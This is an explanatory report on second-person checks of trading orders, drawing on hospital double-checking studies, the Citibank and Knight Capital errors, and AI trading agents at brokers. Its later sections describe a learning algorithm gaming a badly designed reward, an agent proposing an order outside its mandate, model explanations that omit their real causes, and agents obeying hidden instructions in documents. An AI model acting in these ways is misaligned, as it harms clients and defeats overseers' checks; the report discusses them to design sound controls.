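Neither ESMA's briefing nor the FCA's review of ten trading firms gives a figure for how many mistaken orders a second person catches. A firm's records rarely give one either, because they list the errors the checker stopped, but the errors the checker missed are known only if somebody notices them later.

The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before a patient receives it, and from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence to support them.

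### Double-checking medicines

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. In the studies that reported compliance, nurses did the required check for 52% to 97% of doses. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the second nurse checked independently or was "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second what to expect.

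Priming is very common. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For another 92.5%, a second nurse took part but heard at least some of the details from the first.

These double-checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses for which nurses skipped or cut short the check. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in timing. The comparison is imprecise because the second group had only 231 doses. After adjustment for other factors, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

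Where the hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose, they did so for about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Perhaps the nurses asked for a second check when they had a particular doubt, so the second nurse knew what to look for. Or nurses who ask for help may be more careful in general.

A randomised trial reported in March 2026 tested independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared and gave medicines in a simulation, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs, with 640 chances to catch an error across 1,160 doses.

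| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by two nurses checking independently |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The second nurse helped only the experienced group, because the drop among the newer nurses could easily be chance. The newer nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They seem to have relied on the second nurse to find what they missed, which psychologists call social loafing. The paired check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

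*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. The same 29% reduction may be worth more to a trading firm, which can lose tens of millions of dollars on one order.

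### Sharing a check with a person or a machine

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, proposed that how hard people work depends on how reliable they think the other parts of the system are, so engineers' usual assumption that each backup adds to safety fails when the backups are people.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had people monitor an automated process and cross-check it for failures, either alone or sharing the job. Those who shared the job did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone. Even with their results combined, they did no better than one person working alone. Other participants who shared the job but expected feedback on their own performance worked as hard as people working alone, and having two of them did help.

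In a 32-minute rail control simulation, 198 participants worked in pairs to find misrouted trains (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2026, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*). Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. Interruptions made no detectable difference.

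The partner can also be a machine, and the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly is called automation bias. In the experiment behind *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspected products for defects, and some believed a robot was helping. According to Pinker, in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, those who worked alone found an average of 4.2 defects out of 5, while those who thought they had a robot partner found 3.2. A risk analyst looking at an order that has passed a dozen automatic tests is in a similar position to the people who thought a robot was helping.

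None of these percentages will hold for trading. The analyst hardly ever meets an error, while the nurses in the trial met them constantly, so the analyst is probably less alert. Software can also do most of the matching in a trading check, such as comparing the quantity on the ticket with the client's message. That leaves people with the analysis, the kind of task McMullan and colleagues' participants did worse on.

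Loafing and priming affect people in general, not just nurses, so there is good reason to expect both on a trading floor. But a trading firm can do more than a hospital ward to prevent them. Two nurses usually stand at the same bedside and talk, whereas an analyst can work in another room, from a different data feed, without hearing the trader's account first.

### When two readers miss the same error

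Suppose two people read the same order, and each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher:

chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here q is the share of errors that each reader misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The first term is the share of errors both would miss by chance, and the second is the additional share both miss because of what they have in common. If q is 20% and ρ is 0.5, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of errors.

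| Correlation | Errors that both readers miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

The last column matters most to a trading firm. The trader is usually the first reader, so the errors that reach the analyst are the ones the trader missed. An analyst who would catch 80% of random errors may catch only 40% of the errors a trader has missed.

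A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In the nurses' trial, nurses working alone missed about 34% of errors. If two such nurses missed errors independently, both would miss 11%, but the pairs missed 22%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. Loafing may account for part of that correlation, because the formula assumes that people try as hard in a pair as they do alone.

Adding a third reader often helps less than improving the information readers see. If faulty data on the screen hides 10% of errors from everyone, and each reader misses a ninth of the rest, then one reader misses 20% of all errors, two miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%. If the firm fixed the data, a single reader would miss 11.1%, the same as two readers working with the faulty data.

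### Two payments that passed every reader

In 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it received Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it intended to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of principal in the bank while it processed a restructuring of the loan. BTW Media reports that Citibank also sent out the principal, to 315 accounts.

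Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure for such payments, a maker entered the details, a checker verified them and an approver approved the payment. The loan software sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode that default, according to the law firm Cadwalader. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to tick three boxes and enter an internal account number for each. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* recounts the court's finding that all three employees believed the box labelled "PRINCIPAL" was enough. According to BTW Media, the final warning showed neither the total nor that principal would leave the bank.

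The correlation between the readers was 1 for this error because they shared a false belief about how the software worked. A fourth reader with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the software could have caught the error by asking how much money was about to leave the bank, since the total of roughly $902 million was more than 100 times the interest due.

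Staff found the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return the money. They were owed about $559 million on their loans, according to the appeal court's opinion, *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020*. A lower court let them keep the money. The appeal court reversed that decision in September 2022, partly because there were enough warning signs for the lenders to know the payment was a mistake. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

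In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), citing an internal account seen by the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*.

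The first two employees had the payment in front of them and missed the error. The third caught it by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. It is hard to believe that either of the first two read the amount and thought it plausible, so they may not have read it at all. A limit on the size of a credit would have stopped the payment without relying on anyone's attention.

Both cases became public because the checks failed. Nobody reports the mistaken payments that a checker stopped, so the cases help explain how readers fail together but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

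### Making the second reader more independent

If a screen is wrong, two people who use it will make the same mistake. A second reader at Citigroup in 2022 would have been misled by the same faulty value field as the first. Separate screens are little better if the same database feeds both, so the firm needs to know where each figure on the checker's screen comes from.

A checker who has seen the trader's figure tends to look for reasons why it is right. The firm can reduce this tendency by having the checker work out the expected quantity from the client's instruction before the system reveals the order. For the £12 million order in the earlier example, the analyst would have calculated 1.2 million shares from the fund manager's target and the current holding, then seen an obvious mismatch with the 2 million on the ticket.

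Knowing that someone else has approved an order makes people less careful. Pinker quotes Cymek's remark that radiologists slack off when they know a colleague has already checked a mammogram. If a firm wants two people to check its largest orders, neither should see the other's decision until both have recorded their own. Automatic tests can have the same effect as a colleague's approval. An analyst who sees a screen full of green ticks may assume that the order is correct, when the tests may have covered only its price and size. It would be better to show what the tests did not cover.

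Rank is harder to deal with. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, mentions that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A junior risk analyst checking an order from the firm's most profitable trader is likely to feel the same. The system can hide the trader's name during the first comparison, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on who placed the order. But the analyst will need the name later to check permissions and ask questions, and in a small firm will often guess it anyway. Managers can probably help more by backing analysts who reject an order that turns out to be correct.

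Zhao and colleagues also found that nurses skip checks when they are busy, no second nurse is free or they think the risk is low. Reminders, training with feedback and audits using barcode records led to more checks, although few studies had evaluated these measures. Doing more checks does not make them independent, as the Sydney hospital found.

### Why rare errors teach reviewers to approve

Return to the firm that holds 200 orders a day. Assume that 1 order in 10,000 is wrong, that reviewers catch 80% of the errors and that they mistakenly reject 1% of the correct orders. Over a year of 250 trading days, the results would be:

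| | Rejected | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken orders | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct orders | 500 | 49,495 | 49,995 |
| Total | 504 | 49,496 | 50,000 |

Only 4 of the 504 rejections, or 0.8%, concern a real error. The reviewers perform well by most standards, catching four errors in five and wrongly rejecting only one correct order in a hundred. But there are so many correct orders that wrongly rejecting even 1% of them produces far more rejections than the real errors do.

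With four reviewers, each would see about one real error and wrongly reject about 125 orders a year. Every wrong rejection delays a trade and may bring a complaint from the desk. Releasing an order without reading it saves four minutes and has no bad consequence in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Over time, reviewers learn to approve orders by default, much as Citigroup's traders may have learned to click through warnings they saw too often.

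A manager can make this worse by paying bonuses for accuracy or for few complaints, because those measures favor a reviewer who releases every order unread. That reviewer would make 5 wrong decisions on 50,000 orders, while the careful reviewers in the table make 501.

The best remedy is to hold orders that are more likely to be wrong. If the firm used the test for unusual orders described earlier, and 2 of the 200 orders held each day were wrong, reviewers with the same skill would reject about 3.6 orders a day. About 45% of those rejections, or 1.6 a day, would be real errors. When nearly half of rejections are correct, reviewers have reason to keep looking and traders have reason to take rejections seriously.

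Reducing false rejections helps less. Reviewers could avoid many of them if they were allowed to call the trader or the client before deciding, but even if this cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%, the original firm would still wrongly reject 50 orders a year while stopping 4 errors.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm with five real errors a year among its held orders would need 12 years to collect 60, but it can plant 60 in a few weeks. The test should run in a copy of the review system that is not connected to any trading venue, so that a planted order cannot trade even if a reviewer releases it.

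The firm plants the errors in copies of past orders, as it does when it tests its limits. Someone outside the review team should choose the errors and keep the list. That person or a colleague has to play the client and the trader on the telephone, because a reviewer who does the job properly will call them. The reviewers should have the same screens, data and time as on a normal day.

The planted errors should include some that no automatic limit would stop:

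- an extra zero on an order that remains below the hard block
- a target holding entered as the quantity to buy
- a hedge in the wrong direction
- an out-of-date price that appears on both the trader's screen and the checker's
- an order that matches its instruction but falls outside the algorithm's mandate
- an error in an order that a senior manager has apparently approved.

The firm should report the results separately for each type of error, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards. Although 95% drew up the correct volume of the drug, only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy. Participants also completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check, so the overall score did not show that they had mostly skipped it.

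Once the firm knows which type of error its reviewers miss, it can often help them catch more of those errors by giving them a specific instruction. When researchers added an explicit checklist step telling nurses to verify the patient's identity, detection of identity errors rose by 65 percentage points. For trades, "Confirm with the fund manager how many shares the fund should own tonight" is likely to work better than "Check the quantity".

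A test in which every third order is wrong would overstate the reviewers' catch rate, because they would soon realise that errors were common. Making errors rarer is more realistic but takes longer. If 1 order in 20 is wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 1,200 orders, which would take 80 hours at four minutes each. Four reviewers could share that work over several months. Errors would still be 500 times as common as in their normal work, so the catch rate in the test is best treated as an upper estimate.

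The firm can use the same exercise to measure how strongly two readers' misses are correlated. It gives both readers the same 100 planted errors without letting them confer. If each misses 20, the correlation is 0.5 when they have 12 misses in common and zero when they have 4. The firm could repeat the test after giving the second reader a separate data source, to see whether the overlap shrinks enough to justify the expense.

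### How much a perfect score proves

A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors may still miss some in future. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of getting through 60 tests without a miss would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. To show that the miss rate was below 1%, the firm would need about 300 tests without a miss.

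Imperfect scores are also less precise than they look. If the reviewers miss 12 of the 60, the best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%, so a fall to 9 misses the following year would be weak evidence of improvement.

These calculations apply only to errors like the planted ones and to the people who took the test. If one experienced analyst caught all 60 errors, the firm has learned very little about how many the colleague who covers during holidays would catch.

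Reviewers should receive their own results as well as the team's. In Cymek's experiment, expecting individual feedback stopped people from leaving the work to each other. Regular tests also counteract the effect of errors being rare, because a reviewer who finds ten planted errors a month is less likely to forget what an error looks like.

### Measuring the check in daily use

ESMA wants firms to have systematically available performance indicators for their pre-trade controls, to help them spot risky practices and judge whether their limits are suitable. These indicators and the trigger counts ESMA also expects cover automatic controls, but a firm could easily keep similar figures on the people who review held orders.

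Having an independent person recheck a sample of approvals from the original documents is a poor way to find missed errors. In the example, reviewers miss one error a year among nearly 50,000 released orders, so a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including it. A sample is much better for showing whether the check took place. The system's logs show whether the analyst opened the fund manager's instruction before releasing the order, and when. The Sydney hospital would have learned more from such a record than from its signatures, because two people had taken part in most of the checks that failed to meet its policy.

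The override rate is the share of held orders that reviewers release. Careful reviewers in the example would produce a rate of 99%, so a high rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping. Comparisons between people are more informative. If each of four reviewers handles 12,500 orders a year, each should reject about 125. A reviewer who rejects 15 either receives orders with unusually few errors or isn't reading them. The firm can also compare how often reviewers reject orders from senior and junior traders. To check for deference, it can test reviewers with planted errors of the same kind and difficulty under senior and junior names. If reviewers catch fewer of the errors under senior names, deference is the likely reason.

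Time per decision is most useful for detecting reviews that were too short. An analyst who releases an order in six seconds can't have compared it with the client's instruction. A long review is weaker evidence of a careful check, because the analyst may have been waiting for someone to answer the telephone. The double-checks in Sydney took an average of 6.4 minutes and made no measurable difference. A sudden fall in review times during the first half hour of trading would suggest that the firm holds more orders for review than its reviewers can handle.

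Near misses provide the only evidence about real errors, so each report should record who found the error, when and by what means. If reconciliation staff keep finding errors that reviewers released, the second check is weak even if no money was lost. But the numbers will be small. If reviewers caught four errors last year and other staff found one they had missed, the firm might claim a catch rate of 80%. With only five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%, and there may have been others that nobody found.

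Changes in the number of near misses are also ambiguous. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to *Citigroup mistakenly deposited $81 trillion into a client's account, instead of $280*, a Reuters report published by Ammon News. Staff could have made fewer mistakes or reported fewer of them, or the fall could be due to chance. Planted errors also help here, because the firm knows how many there were.

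The firm can then use its measured catch rate in the earlier calculation of when a hold is worth the delay. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors that traders overlook in tests, instead of the 80% assumed there, the minimum chance of an error that justifies holding the $50 million order rises from about 1 in 240 to about 1 in 120.

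## Catching an algorithm that acts outside its instructions

A reviewer who is good at spotting mistyped quantities may still miss trading that the firm did not approve, because each order can look normal. Such trading may be deliberate or accidental. An algorithm may trade something outside its mandate, or run on software or settings that nobody authorised. It may also trade only what its mandate permits, but in a way that the law or the firm's rules forbid.

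| Cause | Would a check on order size see it? | Controls most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Only if it makes a single order too large | Cumulative limits and reconciliation, followed by kill functionality |
| Unapproved change to the model | Rarely | Change approval, and comparing the running version with the approved one |
| Gradual drift | Late, if at all | Comparison with the mandate and with the last fully tested version |
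| Manipulative order pattern | Rarely | Real-time monitoring and market-abuse surveillance |
| Learning system that pursues its target in an unapproved way | Rarely | Comparison with the instruction and mandate, real-time monitoring and surveillance |

### Knight Capital: large losses from small trades

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades that averaged about 100 shares each. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in SMARS, a router that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues.

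SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers.

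When the programme started, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions, or about 1,500 a second, for 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Judging by the size of Knight's final positions, an average execution was worth around $1,700, too small for any sensible size limit to stop.

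Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it would have exposed the fault almost at once. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

A cumulative limit would also have worked. The unwanted shares went into an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

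The account also held other positions, so Knight might have needed a higher limit for ordinary business. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

Knight relied on people to notice the problem instead. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

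At the open, senior staff saw large positions building. But their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the software installation could have prevented the incident at Knight. No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review. A colleague could have checked the eight servers in a few minutes. Second verification would therefore have been very useful at Knight if applied to the installation rather than the trades.

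Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised how narrowly Knight had responded to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

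### When to use the kill functionality

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Staff should usually stop the trading before looking for the cause. Knight's eventual loss averaged more than $10 million for each minute the fault continued. A mistaken shutdown would have lost Knight some business and annoyed its customers, but the damage would probably have been far smaller.

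If the algorithm can still send orders, the firm has to block new ones as well as cancel those that haven't been executed. It then has to decide what to do with the positions it already holds. Knight still had unwanted positions in 154 stocks after it stopped the orders.

A firm doesn't always need to shut an algorithm down completely. ESMA describes stopping it in only one instrument, in one market or for one client, as well as stopping it entirely or withdrawing from a market. It expects firms to write these responses down in advance and match them to the disruption a breach could cause. For a fault like Knight's, where staff could not tell which component was responsible, the widest response would have been safest.

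Some shutdowns can be automatic. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that stopped by themselves when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had nothing similar for SMARS.

### Two Sigma and changes to a model

At Knight, the trades did not match the customers' orders. An unapproved change to an investment model is harder to spot because it changes the target the firm would normally check the orders against.

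In a 2025 case, the SEC alleged that Two Sigma, a US hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, had waited four years to address vulnerabilities that its employees had noticed in its investment models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). The case included unauthorised changes that an employee had made to models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered an alleged breach of whistleblower protections. It voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

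Suppose the London firm has a model that sets a target holding for each of 1,000 stocks. Someone changes one setting without approval, and the target for an engineering company rises from 25,000 shares to 40,000. The algorithm then buys 40,000 shares at £5, for £200,000. A risk analyst who checks the order finds that it matches the model's target. The mandate permits the stock, the price is right, and the order is far too small for the firm to hold for review.

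The firm needs to control changes to the model's code and settings. It can restrict who may make them and require a second person to approve each one before it takes effect. The system should record the model's version and settings with every order and block orders from any unapproved version. The firm can also run the approved version on the same data as the live model. In this example, the approved version would produce a target of 25,000 shares, and the firm could investigate why the live model produced 40,000.

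These controls help only if someone acts on what they reveal. Part of the SEC's complaint against Two Sigma was that employees had recognised the weaknesses years before the firm addressed them.

### Gradual drift and manipulative patterns

A firm can also change an algorithm's behaviour through a series of approved adjustments. ESMA warns that small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm recalibrates an algorithm 40 times and each change makes its typical order 2% larger, the typical order more than doubles, even though no single change would look important.

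The firm should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with the version it is replacing. It can set a limit on the total difference from the tested version and retest the algorithm when a new version reaches that limit. ESMA does not specify a limit, so the firm has to choose one and justify it.

Order size is only one thing to measure. An algorithm approved to close its positions by the end of each day may begin to hold some overnight, or one approved for large companies may trade more and more in small ones. These changes are easy to detect if the mandate specifies the holding period and the permitted stocks rather than just "UK shares".

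Manipulation usually depends on a sequence of orders. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Each order may be ordinary in size and within the mandate, so surveillance software has to examine new orders, cancellations and trades together, on both sides of the market.

Real-time monitoring and later surveillance complement each other. Monitoring staff may notice that an algorithm is suddenly cancelling far more orders than usual and suspend it within minutes. Surveillance staff can later examine the full sequence of orders and how prices responded, then decide whether it looks like manipulation or an algorithm responding to a volatile market. ESMA expects staff who respond to real-time alerts to keep the market-abuse rules in mind, so the two groups should work together.

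### Learning systems and unapproved methods

A learning system adjusts its behaviour to improve a score, called a reward. If the score leaves out something the firm cares about, the system may find a way of trading that nobody approved. In the FINRA post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists poorly designed rewards among the risks of AI agents because they may lead to decisions that harm investors, firms or markets.

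Suppose the London firm trains an execution algorithm to buy shares at the lowest average price but forgets to penalise unfinished orders. The algorithm may learn to buy only when the price dips. On a day when the price keeps rising, it buys 150,000 of the 400,000 shares the fund manager wanted. The average price looks excellent, and every child order is small. Repeatedly comparing the quantity bought with the instruction during the day would reveal the problem while there was still time to finish the purchase.

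The firm then has to complete the order and correct the reward. If it only adds a rule requiring the algorithm to finish by the close, the algorithm may learn to do most of its buying in the last few minutes, which could disrupt the market. Developers should test the new version for such effects before the firm uses it.

A short passage in ESMA's 2026 briefing covers systems in which AI produces a trading signal and a conventional algorithm turns it into orders, often without human intervention. It mentions reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI. Some of this technology is non-deterministic, meaning it can produce different outputs from the same input, and ESMA wants firms to consider this when setting pre-trade controls.

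Testing alone can't rule out a rare bad signal. Suppose one in every 10,000 signals a system produces is outside its mandate. The system would pass 300 test runs without a fault about 97% of the time, but at 40,000 signals a day in live trading, it would produce about four bad signals daily. The part of the system that sends orders therefore needs its own limits, which the model cannot change. The firm should also save each signal as it occurs, because running the model again may not reproduce it.

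ESMA says it would be good practice to retest an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component. This is simple enough for a firm that retrains its model every month and tests each version before release. But if a model keeps learning while it trades, it changes continually, and the firm cannot test every version. It would be safer to let the live model trade with fixed settings while a separate copy learns, and then to test and approve that copy before it replaces the live one.

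ESMA also expects algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It bases this on the existing requirement that compliance staff have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. Firms should therefore be able to describe what data a model uses, what it is designed to achieve and how its output influences orders. ESMA does not ask for a written reason for every trade.

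ESMA says the EU's AI Act does not currently list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list is subject to annual review. Trading firms therefore don't have to meet the Act's strict obligations for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, but its transparency requirements may still apply if people interact directly with the trading system. Neither MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, but both apply to algorithms that use it. ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments.

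### Language-model agents that can trade

A language-model agent uses software tools to carry out instructions written in ordinary language. At a broker, those tools might let it read a client's positions, look up prices and draft or place orders. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that ten retail brokers and platform vendors had connected agents to live accounts between January and June 2026. Some agents could only read accounts, some drafted orders for clients to approve, and others traded from separate accounts without approval.

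For *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, Inskip (2026) used funded accounts to test these services at seven US brokers. StockBrokers.com, a broker comparison site, published her guide on 31 July 2026 and updated it on 2 November.

| Broker | Must the client approve each order from an agent? |
|---|---|
| TradeStation | Yes |
| Webull | Yes on the connection that Webull hosts; other connections rely on limits set by the client |
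| Interactive Brokers | Yes by default, with an exception for some qualified clients |
| Robinhood | Only if the client turns approvals on, for agents from outside companies |
| Moomoo | Only if the client chooses to |
| tastytrade | No, but the agent must first do a trial run of the exact order |
| Public | No; for its own agents, the client approves the strategy once |

These arrangements change quickly. On 1 June, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a new connection to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said that clients would approve every trade it proposed. On 21 October, the company launched Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent submit orders itself. The agent can trade only with cash that the client has moved into a separate part of the account. It may not borrow money or sell shares short, and its orders expire at the end of the day.

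Some of the features are not yet available to everyone. Interactive Brokers lists Autonomous Trading as planned for clients of its US company. In November, Robinhood was still introducing its approval setting for outside agents. Charles Schwab's chief executive said in October that the firm would build its own connection for AI tools, which would let clients check balances and do research but not move money. Schwab has not announced a date.

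Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported when the service launched in May. These notices help customers spot unwanted trades and disconnect the agent, but unlike requests for approval, they arrive after the agent has traded.

Client approval at these brokers is a form of second verification, but weaker than a check by risk management. The client may have given the agent an unclear instruction and may have no other source of information. Retail clients also trade much smaller amounts than the £10 million orders that the London firm holds.

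There is less public evidence about how trading firms themselves use agents. Ruppert says FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore various types of agent, including trade execution agents, which analyse the market, develop strategies and carry out trades. He says human oversight of these agents varies, but he does not name any firms or say which require a person to approve each order.

FINRA's guidance leaves that choice to firms. The *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider where people should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. Ruppert warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended and that complicated reasoning can make its decisions hard to trace. His post does not create new legal requirements. In October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, confirmed that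 AI doesn't change firms' supervisory obligations, as IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reported. He also wanted firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results.

### Why an agent's stated reason is not independent evidence

A language-model agent can usually give a clear reason for a trade. But the same model produces the order and the reason, so a mistake in one may also be in the other. If the agent misreads the client's position, for example, it may propose the wrong order and cite the misread position as its reason.

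Inskip found a different kind of mistake when she asked Claude to plan a trade on USO, a fund that tracks the oil price. She expected USO to rise from about $128 to $140 within two weeks. Claude proposed a spread, buying an option to purchase USO at $130 and selling another at $140. It preferred options expiring on 21 August to those expiring a week earlier, partly because they gave her an extra week for nearly the same cost.

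That reason was wrong for someone who expected the price to rise so soon. Inskip estimated that if USO reached $140 on 13 August, the spread with the earlier expiry would be worth about $8.30 a share and the later one $6.30, a difference of about $200 on a standard contract for 100 shares. Claude's other reason for the later date was sound, since many more of those options were outstanding and they should therefore be easier to trade. The proposed trade might still have been reasonable, but Inskip could judge it only by checking the calculation herself.

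A trading system may explain an order with an accurate statement that isn't the real reason for it. Research on language models has found that their explanations can leave out factors that influenced their answers. A checker should therefore test the system's explanation against other records.

Suppose the London firm's agent proposes buying 300,000 shares at £5. It explains that the firm has sold 300,000 shares it does not own and needs to hedge the position. The checker looks up the following evidence:

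| Evidence | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Positions | Another trader bought 300,000 shares at 10:02, so the firm no longer needs a hedge |
| Data-access log | The agent last looked up the firm's positions at 09:58 |
| Timing | The agent proposed the order at 10:05 |
| Mandate | The agent may hedge existing positions but may not open new ones |

The explanation matched the information the agent had retrieved, but that information was seven minutes old. The order would have opened a new position worth £1.5 million, which the mandate did not allow. It was too small to trigger any of the firm's size checks. The checker rejected the order, and the firm changed the system to update positions immediately before any hedge.

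Timing can disprove other explanations too. If an agent attributes an order at 10:05 to a news story that appeared at 10:06, the story cannot be the reason. The log may also show that the agent never opened the document it cites, or that it opened a document containing hidden instructions. Inskip warns that an agent may act on text buried in a document that a client has only asked it to summarise.

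A data-access log shows what the agent retrieved, but not how the model used it. The firm's or broker's systems should keep the log, so that the record does not depend on the agent. tastytrade, for instance, labels agents' orders on its server, and the agents cannot remove the labels. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The company says this will help resolve disputes. Such comparisons could also help a firm find instructions that its agents often misinterpret.

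### Human approval or automatic limits

Inskip ranks Interactive Brokers first partly because clients approve orders by default. She would rather delete a mistaken draft than discover that the order has already traded. Approval also lets a person check whether a trade serves its purpose, which limits on size or price don't test. The USO spread, for example, would have passed any normal limit.

But Inskip has 15 years' experience in brokerage and trading strategy, and she checked the calculation. Many clients would probably have accepted Claude's explanation. People also become less careful when they expect a machine to be right, and an agent that explains every order fluently may encourage this.

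Automatic limits are faster and apply the same rule to every order, even on a busy morning. Knight's failure is strong evidence for them, since its staff could see the positions growing and still took 45 minutes to stop the orders. tastytrade's trial run is another useful automatic check because it ensures that the agent submits exactly the order it tested. The broker also lists any checks that did not run. However, it says that passing the trial run does not mean a person has approved the order.

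Whether human review is practical often depends on the number of orders. At four minutes each, a person could review 20 orders a day in 80 minutes, but 2,000 orders would take 133 hours. If the 20 orders are worth £100,000 each, 1 in 200 results from a misunderstanding, and each such mistake costs 2% of the order's value, a reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes would save £120 a day on average, or about £90 an hour. That may barely cover the reviewer's pay. For orders of £1 million, the same work would save £1,200 a day, provided the strategy is slow enough for the delay to cost little.

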